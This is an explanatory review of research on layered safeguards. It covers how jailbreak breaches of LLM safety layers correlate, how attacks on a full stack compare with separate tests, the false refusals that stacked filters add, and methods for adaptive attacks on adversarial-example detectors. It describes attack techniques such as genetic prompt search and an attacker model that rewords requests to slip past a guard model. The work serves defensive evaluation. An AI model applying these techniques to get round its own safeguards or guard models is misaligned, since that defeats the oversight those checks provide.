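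No attacker adapted to the layers in these tests, and Yang warns against treating the results as evidence of protection against one who does. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, leaving only the judge to stop it. A correlation measured on a fixed set of inputs may not hold for the inputs such an attacker would choose.

### Three quantities that sound alike

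An adaptive attacker makes it unclear which inputs the correlation should describe. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) separates three quantities that earlier work tended to confuse.

- **The same request breaches both layers in separate attacks.** The attacker searches for a new prompt against each layer. The evaluator then counts the harmful requests for which both searches succeeded.
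- **The same prompt breaches both layers.** Both layers receive an identical input, as the formula for $p_{\text{both}}$ requires.
- **An attack breaches the assembled stack.** The attacker searches against all the layers together, as a real attacker would have to.

Suppose one prompt gets a harmful request past a filter for odd-looking text, but a guard model catches it. A reworded prompt gets past the guard model, but the filter blocks it. The request has breached each layer in a separate attack, but an attack on the stack succeeds only if the attacker can find a third prompt that gets past both. This matters because separate attacks are the easiest to run, and their results can be mistaken for the numbers needed for the formula.

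If each layer only accepts or blocks a prompt, any prompt that gets through the stack would also get through each layer alone. A perfect attacker could therefore breach the stack only on requests where it can also breach every layer separately, so the overlap between the separate attacks is an upper limit on breaches of the stack. This limit can fail if the search sometimes misses attacks that exist, or if one layer changes what another receives.

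### Seven safeguards and a control

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three quantities on seven safeguards. Their main target was Vicuna-7B, an open language model with weak safety training, and they repeated the work on the more cautious Llama-2-7b-chat. They used 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. The main attack was a genetic search that recombined framing sentences around each request and kept the versions that worked best.

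The search adapted to each safeguard. It could return only prompts that the filter under attack would accept, and when a safeguard changed how the model generated its answer, the search optimised against the changed output. The table gives the breach rate for each safeguard on Vicuna, over three runs of 100 requests.

| Safeguard | How it works | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.74 |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks prompts containing a stretch of text that a language model finds improbable | 0.72 |
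| Token-anomaly statistic | Blocks unusual text using surface features, without a model | 0.74 |
| Middle-layer probe | Classifies the prompt from activity in the middle of the target model | 0.73 |
| Early-layer probe | Does the same from an earlier layer | 0.75 |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds a fixed instruction that encourages refusals | 0.75 |
| Perturbation aggregator | Runs four copies of the prompt with some characters changed and returns an answer from the majority | 0.65 |
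| Guard model | Uses a separate model to classify the prompt and the response | 0.03 |

Only the guard model made a large difference to the breach rate. The aggregator made a modest one, and the other five left the rate within the margin of error for the undefended model.

The most useful part of the design is the control, in which Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same search against the undefended model three times with different random seeds. Comparing those runs shows how much two sets of results agree when there are no safeguards. Without that comparison, readers could easily mistake this ordinary agreement for a weakness that two safeguards share.

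### Separate attacks agree as much as repeated attacks

The three comparisons between undefended runs gave correlations of 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, an average of 0.620. Among the fifteen pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model, correlations ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Five pairs exceeded the undefended average, but by at most 0.026. The median 95% interval for a single pair was 0.343 wide, so no pair was distinguishable from two attacks on the undefended model.

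Much of this agreement arises because some requests are easier to get answered than others. After Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each request succeeded without a defence, the average correlation among the fifteen pairs fell by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. When they used a statistical model of difficulty instead, they attributed 83% of the correlation to difficulty.

Errors in grading probably don't explain the result. An automated grader judged each response five times, and the majority verdict counted. Two sets of its verdicts on identical responses had a correlation of 0.926, much higher than the 0.620 between attacks. A human annotator, one of the researchers, disagreed with the grader fairly often on difficult responses. When the human labels replaced the grader's verdicts where available, the control correlation fell to 0.594, and no pair that excluded the guard model had a higher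 correlation than that.

The finding is weaker evidence about safeguards than it may seem, because five of the six safeguards in these pairs hardly affected the attack. Testing two of those five separately is almost the same as testing the undefended model twice, so the results should agree about as much as the control runs do. The experiment cannot show whether two effective safeguards would miss the same attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that their method works only where defences sometimes fail, and that measuring strong safeguards remains an open problem.

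Pairs with the guard model had much lower correlations, between 0.014 and 0.110, mostly because the guard model's breach rate was low rather than because the layers were diverse. Given their breach rates, the highest possible correlation between the guard model and the likelihood filter is 0.11, and the measured average was 0.110. Almost every request that got past the guard model in its own test also got past the filter in a separate test.

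On Llama-2, the undefended attack succeeded on only about 15% of requests, so a handful of requests could change the result. The three control correlations were 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171. After two runs, the control correlation was 0.504 and no pair exceeded it, which seemed to confirm the finding on Vicuna. The third run removed that apparent confirmation, so two runs are evidently too few to establish a baseline.

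### The same prompts through every layer

To test whether safeguards fail on the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the final prompts from all eight searches, one against each safeguard and one with no defence. They then ran all 800 prompts through every safeguard on Vicuna and through the undefended model.

| Safeguard | Prompts blocked, of 800 | Correlation with no defence | Breach rate |
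|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 0 | 1.000 | 0.735 |
| Early-layer probe | 0 | 1.000 | 0.735 |
| Token-anomaly statistic | 7 | 0.981 | 0.728 |
| Middle-layer probe | 30 | 0.942 | 0.711 |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 0 | 0.645 | 0.713 |
| Perturbation aggregator | 0 | 0.440 | 0.570 |
| Guard model | 786 | 0.071 | 0.014 |

The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe have a correlation of 1.000 because neither blocked anything, so both returned the undefended model's answers. The correlation alone is not evidence that the two mechanisms share a serious weakness.

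A block rate can be equally misleading. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but its results had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the undefended model because it mostly blocked prompts that would have failed anyway. The token-anomaly statistic blocked only 295, but its correlation with the undefended model was 0.520 because it stopped more prompts that would have worked. An evaluator can only tell these cases apart by also running the same prompts without a defence.

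These prompts also show why attacks seemed to transfer so well between safeguards. Excluding the guard model, a search's prompts succeeded 71.7% of the time against the safeguard they targeted and 69.5% against the others. Four of the seven safeguards hardly changed the model's behaviour, so the attacker had little to adapt to. The high transfer is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards share a weakness, which is what high transfer usually suggests. The results for shared prompts come from one run of each search, so how much they would vary between runs is unknown.

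### Attacking the assembled stack

For the third quantity, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked all the safeguards on Vicuna together. They compared the breach rate with a prediction based on the separate attacks. The prediction counted a request as breached only if the separate attacks had succeeded against every safeguard. Because the guard model stopped nearly everything, they also tested the other six safeguards without it, as well as four pairs of safeguards.

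| Stack | Predicted from separate attacks | Measured | Best single safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.017 | 0.023 | 0.030 |
| Six, without the guard model | 0.473 | 0.573 | 0.647 |
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly statistic | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Both probes | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal-priming prompt | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Token-anomaly statistic and aggregator | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

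The measured breach rate exceeded the prediction in every row. The difference was statistically significant in five rows, but not for the full stack. It was 0.100 for the six safeguards and between 0.067 and 0.087 for the pairs. The pattern was the same for Llama-2, where the six safeguards had a predicted rate of 0.013 and a measured rate of 0.063.

None of the pairs did better than its stronger member. The six safeguards together improved on the best single safeguard, from 0.647 to 0.573, although the 95% intervals overlap. A defender relying on the separate tests would have expected more than twice that improvement.

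Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a prediction from separate tests is a best case, and they attribute the gap between that prediction and the stack's actual performance to interactions between the safeguards. Their advice to measure the assembled stack is sound, but their explanation is less convincing, because much of the gap would appear even if no safeguard did anything.

### How much of the gap could be chance

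Pairing the likelihood filter with the token-anomaly statistic is a useful test of the explanation. Both inspect the prompt and either accept or block it, without changing what the model receives. A prompt that gets past both must also get past each one alone, so a perfect search could not produce a measured rate above the prediction. The same is true of the two probes. For these pairs, the gap has to come from randomness in the search, the model's answers or the grading.

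The control runs give an idea of how large this effect could be. Each undefended run breached 0.74 of requests, and the average correlation between runs was 0.62. Two runs would therefore both succeed on

$$0.74^2+0.62\times0.74\times0.26\approx0.67$$

of requests. Now imagine two safeguards that do nothing. Testing them separately would predict a breach rate of 0.67 for the pair, but attacking the pair would breach 0.74. This gives a gap of 0.07 with no safeguards at all, about the same size as the gaps that Alotaibi and Ahmed measured for pairs.

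The effect grows with the number of safeguards, because the evaluator counts a request as protected after a single unlucky search. How often six runs would all succeed depends on both the correlation and how difficulty varies between requests. The statistical model that Alotaibi and Ahmed fitted gives an overlap of about 0.48, and a beta distribution with a correlation of 0.62 gives 0.56. Six safeguards that did nothing could therefore produce a gap of 0.18 to 0.26, well above the 0.10 in the experiment. On Llama-2, the beta calculation gives an overlap of about 0.01, close to the predicted rate of 0.013.

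This arithmetic is not in the paper. Alotaibi and Ahmed use the control runs to judge correlations between safeguards, but not the gap between predicted and measured breach rates. The calculation is approximate because the real searches started from prompts that had worked against the undefended model and then adapted to each safeguard. Interactions between safeguards may still contribute to the gap, especially for pairs that include the priming prompt or the aggregator, which change how the model responds, but the data don't show that interactions are needed to explain it.

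A fairer prediction would give the attacker several searches against each safeguard and count a request as breached if any search succeeded. The attack on the assembled stack would have to be given the same number of attempts. Repeated attempts also matter for the security claim, because a real attacker can try again. By the same arithmetic, at least one of two undefended runs would succeed on about 0.81 of requests, compared with 0.74 for a single run.

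The quality of the search can even reverse the result. An earlier version of the study also tested six safeguards on Vicuna without the guard model. The breach rate predicted from the separate attacks was 0.19, but the attack on the assembled stack found no acceptable prompt for any of the 100 requests. That version concluded that separate tests made the stack look weaker than it was. The current version found a breach rate of 0.573 and concluded the opposite.

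The search may not explain the whole reversal, because other things also changed between the versions, including the filters' thresholds. But the current search does keep blocked candidates and use them to produce new ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that discarding them could make the search collapse early and understate what an attacker can reach. Of the three explanations for a failed joint attack, the earlier version favoured "no solution within the budget", but a weak optimiser was always possible.

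### One guard model and two attacks

Even a carefully measured breach rate for one layer may not hold for a different attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the separate tests on Vicuna using an attack in which a language model reads the target's reply and rewrites its own prompt. This attack tried a median of 24 candidates per request, compared with 720 for the genetic search.

The attacker model was much less successful than the genetic search against the undefended model and six of the safeguards, as one might expect from its smaller search budget. Without defences, the breach rate was 0.74 for the genetic search and 0.22 for the attacker model. Against the guard model, however, the rate rose from 0.03 to 0.19. Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that the guard model flagged the genetic search's framing sentences as signs of an attack, while the attacker model reworded the request itself to look harmless.

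The two methods also found different weaknesses. Of 300 attempts against the guard model, 3 succeeded with both methods, 6 only with the genetic search and 55 only with the attacker model. An attacker who tried both would have succeeded in 64 attempts, or 21%. A calculation for the whole stack that used the 0.03 from the genetic search would have started with too low a success rate for the guard model.

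With the same threshold in both tests, the likelihood filter blocked every prompt that carried a fixed string of odd-looking text and none of the fluent prompts from the genetic search. Multiplying its breach rate by another layer's makes sense only if both rates describe the same attack, and even then the result covers only that attack.

The numbers may not carry over to current systems. Both targets are small models from 2023, with seven billion parameters each, and each attack is a single prompt. The study is also a preprint. Larger models, longer conversations or better safeguards could change both the breach rates and how strongly they correlate. However, the problem of combining results from separate searches does not depend on model size.

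### The false refusals added by each layer

Correlation has the opposite effect on harmless inputs. If any single layer can refuse a prompt, the stack makes fewer false refusals when the layers refuse the same harmless prompts, as with the hypothetical detectors A and B at the start.

Alotaibi and Ahmed counted a false refusal whenever a harmless prompt failed to get an answer. They used 100 harmless prompts designed as counterparts to the harmful requests, and 400 from a benchmark that tests for excessive refusals. The results for Vicuna were:

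| | Matched prompts | Refusal benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Guard model alone | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| At least one of the seven refuses in separate tests | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Prediction if refusals were independent | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Assembled stack | 0.83 | 0.995 |

Separate tests badly underestimated the stack's unwanted refusals. They predicted that it would refuse 60% of the matched prompts, but it refused 83%, including 23 prompts that no safeguard had refused when tested alone.

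The evidence for interactions is much better here. Nobody was searching for prompts, and the gap was identical in all three runs, so random variation in an attack can't explain it. The priming prompt changes the model's instructions, and the aggregator changes the characters in the user's prompt. Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that the two together caused refusals that neither caused alone, though their data don't isolate this pair.

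The full stack is hard to justify over the guard model alone. Adding the other six safeguards more than tripled false refusals on the matched prompts, from 0.26 to 0.83, while the breach rate under the genetic search fell only from 0.030 to 0.023, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The extra safeguards might be more useful against the attacker model, which got past the guard more often than the genetic search did, but the results for the full stack come from the genetic search.

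The 83% probably overstates what ordinary users would experience, since the test prompts resemble harmful requests. But the same threshold can block a much larger share of one set of prompts than another. The researchers set the filters' thresholds to block about 1% of a collection of general instructions, but the middle-layer probe then blocked 26% of the matched harmless prompts. A defender who checked the threshold only on general instructions would have missed the higher rate.

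On Llama-2, the assembled stack resisted all 300 attacks but also refused every harmless prompt in both sets, as a system that refuses everything would.

### Combining detectors for the worst attack

A defender can combine the detectors' scores into one verdict instead of giving each detector a veto, but a simple average can hide an attack that only one detector recognises. *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks* (Granese, Romanelli and Piantanida, 2024) derives a way to combine scores for a defender who doesn't know which of several attacks to expect.

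Suppose detector $k$ gives a probability $q_k$ that an image is adversarial. The method chooses a combined probability $q$ by solving

$$\min_q\;\max_k\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_k\,\|\,q),$$

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_k\,\|\,q)=q_k\ln\frac{q_k}{q}+(1-q_k)\ln\frac{1-q_k}{1-q}.$$

In this minimax rule, the inner maximum is the largest disagreement between the combined verdict and any one detector, and the outer minimum chooses the verdict that makes this disagreement as small as possible. The defender may be relying on any one of the detectors to recognise the attack, so the rule limits how far the verdict can differ from whichever detector is right.

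Granese and colleagues show that the answer is a weighted average, $q=\sum_k w_kq_k$. The weights maximise the mutual information between the choice of detector and its verdict, which measures how much knowing the detector reduces uncertainty about the verdict. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, a standard iterative procedure, calculates the weights separately for each image and needs no training data. The defender flags the image if $q$ exceeds a threshold.

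With only two possible verdicts, the rule turns out to be simpler than it looks. The divergence is convex in $q_k$, so the largest disagreement always comes from either the highest or the lowest score. Any score strictly between them gets no weight. If $a$ is the lowest score, $b$ is the highest and $H$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome, $H(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$, the combined score satisfies

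$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{H(a)-H(b)}{b-a}.$$

If four detectors give an image scores of 0.99, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02, the average is 0.26, so a threshold of 0.5 would let the image through. The minimax score is 0.51, so the one high score is enough to flag it. Raising two of the low scores to 0.6 would more than double the average but leave the minimax score unchanged. This sensitivity to a single detector also means that one detector can cause a false positive by giving a harmless image a high score.

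Granese and colleagues tested the rule with four small detectors, each trained to recognise PGD attacks that used a different loss. They attacked each image in several ways and counted the defence as successful only if it detected every version that fooled the classifier. This test is stricter than averaging over attacks, and closer to what a defender faces when the attacker can choose among methods.

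On CIFAR-10, the combined detector often did much better than NSS, an established detector that looks for unusual image statistics. The largest improvement was 79.5 percentage points in AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random attack above a random harmless image. That test used 13 simultaneous attacks and a perturbation bound of 0.125, which lets each pixel change by up to about 32 brightness levels. In the same series of tests, the combined detector did slightly worse than NSS when the changes were smaller and closer to the limit of eight levels that many evaluations use.

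The paper also bounds the error on attacks that none of the detectors has encountered. This error is at most the error on the old attacks, plus a distance between the old and new distributions of attack images and a term for any change in the correct labels. The bound can be informative if the new attack resembles the old ones. However, the distance can be as large as 2, while an error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound may guarantee nothing against an attacker who deliberately produces different images.

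The attacker in these tests had full access to the classifier but knew nothing about the defence, so the tests were static even though they combined many attacks. Granese and colleagues suggest that several overlapping detectors could make an adaptive attack impractical, and leave this to future work. There is some reason to doubt this, because the combined score gives an attacker a single condition to penalise and only one weight to tune. An attack by He and colleagues on three detectors at once also used a single score in its objective, and it needed little extra distortion.

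## How to build an adaptive evaluation of a stack

Separate tests of each layer cannot predict what a stack will let through, so an evaluator has to attack the assembled stack. The study of thirteen defences by Tramèr and colleagues is a good place to learn the skills this takes, because it describes failed attempts as well as the attacks that finally worked.

### Thirteen defences and what weakened them

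Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen defences from papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and reported on all of them. They describe three that lacked an adaptive evaluation. Twelve of the thirteen teams behind the defences replied and confirmed the results. Tramèr and colleagues did not choose the defences at random, so weakening all thirteen does not show that every published defence would fail.

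Five of the cases illustrate how far the results moved and why. Each figure is the share of images that the defended classifier still labelled correctly under attack.

| Defence | Original evaluation | Re-examination | Main change to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble trained to disagree | 48% | 0% | Larger steps, more of them, and a second kind of attack |
| Network that keeps only its largest activations, with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% | Gradients averaged over many nearby points |
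| Ensemble with error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | Unstable final operations removed |
| Mixing each input with other images | about 57% | 44% | Mixing step included in the attack |
| One detector per label | 30% | 11% | One label and its detector targeted at a time |

"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" evaluates every defence in the same way. The attackers read the defence's paper for reasons it might fail, then read its code, and wrote down their guesses. After some quick experiments, they built a loss, chose a method to optimise it, and used each failed attempt to revise both.

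The first row shows that the improvements to an attack can be ordinary. The defence's designers had run only ten steps of PGD. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Using 50 steps lowered it to 20%, and 250 steps to 10%, after which more steps made no difference. Three random starts per image lowered it to 7%. Tramèr and colleagues then switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted image that the model mislabels and moves back towards the original. This lowered accuracy to 5%, and repeating the attack a few times reduced it to 0%.

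### The recurring themes

Tramèr and colleagues' main lesson is to keep the attack simple. They stay as close as possible to plain gradient descent and add a component only after the simpler version has failed. This makes failures easier to diagnose, because a loss with four terms can fail in many ways at once.

The first theme is to attack the full defence. The mixing defence blends each input with randomly chosen images and averages the classifier's predictions. Its designers tested it by running several separate attacks and averaging the resulting changes to the image, but averaging ineffective attacks rarely produces an effective one. When Tramèr and colleagues computed gradients through the mixing step, accuracy fell to 43.9%, only slightly above the 42.5% for the same classifier without the defence.

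The second step is to find the parts that matter. One defence combined three networks, four scoring terms, heavy randomness and a detector, but only one of the four terms varied much between labels. Attacking that term alone cut the classifier's accuracy below 5%. The attack did not try to evade the detector, which still caught only 20% of these attacks on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10.

These two pieces of advice conflict when applied to a stack. A reasonable compromise is to run every candidate through all the layers but add penalties only for layers that reject candidates.

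The third theme is the choice of objective. Against the same complicated defence, Tramèr and colleagues first tried to minimise the detector's statistic directly, which took a lot of computation and failed. They then took an ordinary image from another class and altered the input until its representation in an inner layer of the network matched that image's. This succeeded every time on CIFAR-10. The method should suit stacks in which several defence layers use the same representation, because an input that matches an ordinary image there should pass all of them. It also has no penalty weights to set. However, matching the representation gives no assurance that the input will pass a defence layer that works directly on the pixels.

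A worked example of the fourth theme, consistent losses, comes next. The fifth theme is to try several optimisers. The network that keeps only its largest activations has a loss surface full of tiny jumps, so the gradient at any one point is nearly useless. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations at each step of the attack, which then worked almost every time.

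Adversarial training, which trains a model on attack images, can be less effective when combined with another defence. ME-Net, which deletes and reconstructs pixels, kept 32% accuracy when combined with adversarial training, while adversarial training alone gives over 40%. The attack used in training was probably too weak to find the worst images. A defender who trains a stack's detectors on attack images runs the same risk unless the training attack also accounts for the other layers.

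### A better loss value without a stronger attack

The one-detector-per-label defence shows how a loss can look sensible but be inconsistent, meaning that a better loss value does not necessarily make the attack stronger. $Z$ denotes the classifier's logits, and $h_i$ denotes the score from the detector for label $i$, where a high score means that the input looks like a genuine example of that label. The defence checks only the score from the detector for the label that the classifier outputs, and rejects the image if that score is below a threshold.

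The designers' attack on an image with correct label $y$ had two stages. While the classifier still gave the correct label, the attack raised the strongest wrong label's logit relative to $Z_y$. Once the label was wrong, the loss became the highest detector score among all the wrong labels. Tramèr and colleagues describe this second stage as raising every one of those scores, which wastes perturbation budget. The loss strictly rewards only the highest score, but that can belong to the wrong detector. Suppose the correct label is "cat", the threshold is 1 and the attack has reached two images:

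| Image | Classifier's label | "Dog" detector | "Truck" detector | Loss | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Dog | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | Rejected |
| Q | Dog | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.1 | Accepted |

P has the better loss and fails. Q succeeds, but an optimiser that could choose between them would discard it.

A second version of the defence uses the detectors themselves as the classifier. It outputs the label whose detector scores highest and rejects the image if that score is too low. To attack it, the designers again maximised the highest wrong-label score. For an image of a cat, if the cat detector's score rises from 2 to 5 while the dog detector's rises from 1 to 4, the loss improves by 3 but the output is still "cat". Even an unlimited perturbation budget would not guarantee success with this loss.

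Tramèr and colleagues replaced both losses with targeted ones. In the first version, they chose a target label $t$ and raised its logit $Z_t$ relative to the strongest other logit until it led by a small margin $\kappa$. The attack then switched to raising $h_t$, the score of that label's detector, which was the only detector that could reject the image. It no longer needed to raise the target logit because the defence ignores how confident the classifier is. They had considered targeting whichever wrong label the classifier currently gave, but a switch from "dog" to "truck" would lose the progress made against the dog detector. They therefore ran 100 steps for each wrong label and kept the best result.

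This reduced accuracy from 30% to 11% for the first version and from 55% to 37% for the second, both at a 5% false positive rate. The 37% is lower than ordinary adversarial training achieves, but the defence did not collapse, and Tramèr and colleagues do not claim it did.

A consistent loss can still be hard to optimise. A loss of 1 for success and 0 for failure is consistent, but it provides no useful gradient for gradient descent. An inconsistent loss can also work well enough. One of the thirteen defences took a majority vote of three networks, so an attack needed to fool only two. Tramèr and colleagues used a loss that averaged all three, knowing it was inconsistent, and still reduced accuracy to 1.5%.

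For a stack, an evaluator can optimise one quantity and keep score with another. Let $m(x')$ be the number of logits by which the target label trails, and let $s_0,\dots,s_k$ be positive numbers that put the conditions on comparable scales. Then

$$S(x')=\max\left(\frac{m(x')}{s_0},\;\frac{g_1(x')-\tau_1}{s_1},\;\dots,\;\frac{g_k(x')-\tau_k}{s_k}\right)$$

is negative only if the attack meets every condition. In the earlier example with images A, B and C and a limit of 7 on each loss, this score is 3 for A, 3 for B and −1 for C, so it ranks the only successful image first, which equal weights did not. It is less suitable as the quantity to optimise, because its gradient reflects only the worst condition and successive steps may undo each other.

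### Fixing the claim before the attack

The evaluation starts with a written claim that an attack could refute. It should state the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows about each layer, the perturbation budget, any search budget the defender relies on, and the false positive rate of the whole stack.

The stack's false positive rate is easy to get wrong. Four independent layers that each flag 5% of harmless inputs will together flag 18.5%. To keep the stack at 5%, each layer can flag only about 1.3%, so it needs a more lenient threshold than the one in its published test. Otherwise, a stack may look stronger than its best layer only because it rejects more inputs, harmless ones included.

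Removing a layer while keeping the deployed thresholds shows what that layer contributes to this particular system. It is also worth comparing versions with the thresholds reset so that each flags 5% of harmless inputs, to see which version a defender should prefer. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the trade-off over a range of thresholds, since readers may need a different false positive rate. The harmless inputs used to set the thresholds should be separate from those used to measure the final rate.

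The evaluator needs a single program that runs an input through the entire defence and returns the final decision. Carlini and colleagues want defenders to publish this program with their trained models. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defences from a 2018 conference as they spent evaluating them. A rebuilt stack may also differ from the original in a threshold or processing step, in which case the evaluator would be attacking a different defence.

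### Which versions to attack

An attack that fails against the whole stack could be failing for reasons unrelated to the defence. Building up from nothing makes such errors easier to find. For a stack with four detection layers, the runs might be:

| Version | Number of versions | What the result is for |
|---|---|---|
| No detection layers | 1 | Checks that the attack works, and how much repeated runs vary |
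| One layer at a time | 4 | Checks that the attack can handle each layer |
| All layers except one | 4 | Measures what each layer adds to the rest |
| All four layers | 1 | Tests the claim itself |

This takes ten versions, while testing every combination would take sixteen, and the difference grows with the number of layers. The evaluator has to adapt the attack to each version separately. Replaying the images found by attacking the full stack would be a poor measure of how well the smaller versions resist an adaptive attack.

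The first row is also the no-defence control that made it possible to interpret the safeguard correlations. For defences that change the model in other ways besides protecting it, Carlini and colleagues recommend removing the protective parts, leaving the other changes in place, and checking that the attack now succeeds. If it still fails, something that was never meant to provide security is blocking it.

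Removing parts of a defence can also show which parts make it robust. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked ME-Net's classifier without the random deletion and reconstruction, they could not get its accuracy below 10%. Training on damaged images had made the classifier itself somewhat robust, which explained much of the 15% accuracy that remained under their best attack on the full defence.

### Varying the attack

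Optimising the joint loss with a set of weights spread over several orders of magnitude is a reasonable starting point. If the best result comes at the highest or lowest weight tried, the range was too narrow. At least one run should avoid fixed weights, for example by using selective or orthogonal gradient descent. Another can start from inputs that already defeat most of the layers, since these may need only a small further change.

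The loss for the classifier deserves as much care as the penalties. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) measures the effect of this choice on robust classifiers without detectors. It tests two losses with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The first is cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers. The second, DLR, subtracts the correct label's logit from that of its strongest rival, then divides the result by the gap between the first- and third-highest logits. If the logits are 7, 4 and 1 and the correct label has the 7, DLR is $(4-7)/(7-1)=-0.5$. Multiplying all the logits by ten leaves this value unchanged, so an overconfident classifier cannot distort it.

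On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the same classifier gave these results:

| Attack | Accuracy under attack | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy throughout | 37.4% | 648 seconds |
| DLR throughout | 32.5% | 647 seconds |
| Cross-entropy to initialise, then DLR | 31.4% | 648 seconds |
| DLR to initialise, then cross-entropy | 36.5% | 648 seconds |
| DLR against several target labels in turn | 31.3% | 3,294 seconds |

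Changing the loss lowered apparent robustness by six percentage points with no extra compute. The slowest attack was the strongest, but only by a small margin. The choice of loss may well matter more on a stack, where the attack also has to balance the classifier's loss against the penalties.

Running several attacks helps only if they differ. Three of the attacks in the original evaluation of the ensemble trained to disagree were close variants of PGD that all stopped after ten steps, so they shared the same weakness. Carlini and colleagues recommend adding an attack that uses only the system's outputs, one that uses only the final label, and one that reuses adversarial images made against a similar undefended model. A detector can interfere with these attacks too. For instance, attacks that estimate gradients from outputs tend to do badly against randomised systems, so their failure there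 is weak evidence of robustness.

### Checks that can expose a broken attack

Attacks often fail because of an error in the attack itself, and the error is hard to see because the result looks like success for the defence. Carlini and colleagues list relationships that should hold whatever the defence. Those most useful for a stack are:

| Test | Expected result | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Compare many steps with one step | Many steps succeed more often | The step size or gradient is probably wrong |
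| Raise the perturbation budget | Success never falls | The attack is not using its budget properly |
| Remove the limit on changes | Success reaches 100% | The attack or its loss is broken |
| Double the number of steps | Success hardly changes | The search stopped too early |
| Compare with attacks that use no gradients | The gradient attack does better on nearly every input | The defence is hiding its gradients |
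| Try a few hundred thousand random changes on about a hundred inputs | No successes that the main attack missed | The main attack can improve |
| Fix all random choices | The attack succeeds | The attack fails for reasons other than randomness |
| Attack a model known to be weak | The attack succeeds | The new attack may never work on anything |

The test without limits is particularly useful because evaluators don't need to know the correct answer in advance. If an attacker can change each pixel by half of the brightness scale, they can turn any image plain grey, and no classifier can do better than guess. The defence with error-correcting codes reportedly kept nearly 40% accuracy at that budget. Its designers cited the fall in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence that the defence was not hiding gradients. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that it was, because accuracy should have fallen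 much further, and they found a numerically unstable calculation in the code.

The same test revealed a flaw in the evaluation of a detector for doctored speech recordings. The detector transcribes part of a recording and checks that the result matches the beginning of the full transcript. Its designers tried an attack with no limit on distortion, and the detector still caught some of the recordings. Tramèr and colleagues implemented almost the same attack themselves, and it succeeded every time. The median distortion rose only from 41 without the detector to 46 with it, on a scale of 65,536.

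An attacker who can change an image without limit should always defeat a stack of image detectors, because they can submit an ordinary picture of the target class. An attack on a language model behind a filter for harmful answers may fail however long the attacker searches. For these systems, an evaluator can instead weaken the filter deliberately and check that the attack gets through.

Raising the perturbation budget step by step gives a curve of attack success rate, which is more informative than any single point on it. A binary search for each input finds the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds, with far fewer runs than testing every budget. Comparing the curves with and without detection layers shows how much more distortion an attack needs when those layers are present. For text, the evaluation can measure the number of attempts or queries instead of distortion.

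More search should never make an attack weaker. The simplest way to ensure this is to test every image the search passes through and keep any that succeeds. Otherwise, the search can find a successful image and then move on to one that a detector flags, as in the earlier example with a single route. If every success is kept, the success rate within a run cannot fall, so the evaluator has to compare separate runs with different search budgets to check whether more search weakens the attack. Randomness between runs should cause only small drops.

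An evaluation of a randomised layer should account for repeated attempts. One of the thirteen defences misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same image until the defence misclassified it. At a 10% rate, ten submissions would succeed at least once about 65% of the time. If the defence's claim covers repeated attempts, this attack should count. If it covers only one attempt, the evaluator should choose the final image first and then test it with fresh random values, because lucky draws during the search would otherwise inflate the attack's success rate.

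An attack can pass these tests and still be far from the best one. Against the ensemble trained to disagree, accuracy stayed at 10% when the attack ran beyond 250 steps, so the attack appeared to have converged. Yet a different method and more restarts reduced accuracy to zero. Carlini and colleagues call their list neither necessary nor sufficient, and following it mechanically would defeat its purpose. They expect that some useless defences would satisfy every item, and they note that some of the strongest known defences fail at least one.

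### Reporting the worst case

Suppose an evaluator runs two attacks on the same 100 inputs. Attack A succeeds on 40, attack B succeeds on 35, and both succeed on 15. At least one attack succeeds on 60 inputs, so the attack success rate to report is 60%, because a real attacker can try both. Reporting only the better attack would give 40%, and averaging the two would give 37.5%.

In general, let $s_a(x)$ be 1 if attack $a$ succeeds on input $x$ and 0 if it does not. Over $n$ inputs, the worst-case success rate is

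$$\frac1n\sum_x\max_a s_a(x),\qquad\text{not}\qquad \max_a\frac1n\sum_x s_a(x).$$

If two attacks succeed on 40% and 35% of inputs, the share of inputs on which at least one succeeds could be anywhere from 40% to 75%. Evaluators should therefore publish the outcome for each input. This also prevents misleading comparisons in which one defence resists attack A better, another resists attack B better, and each team quotes the result it prefers.

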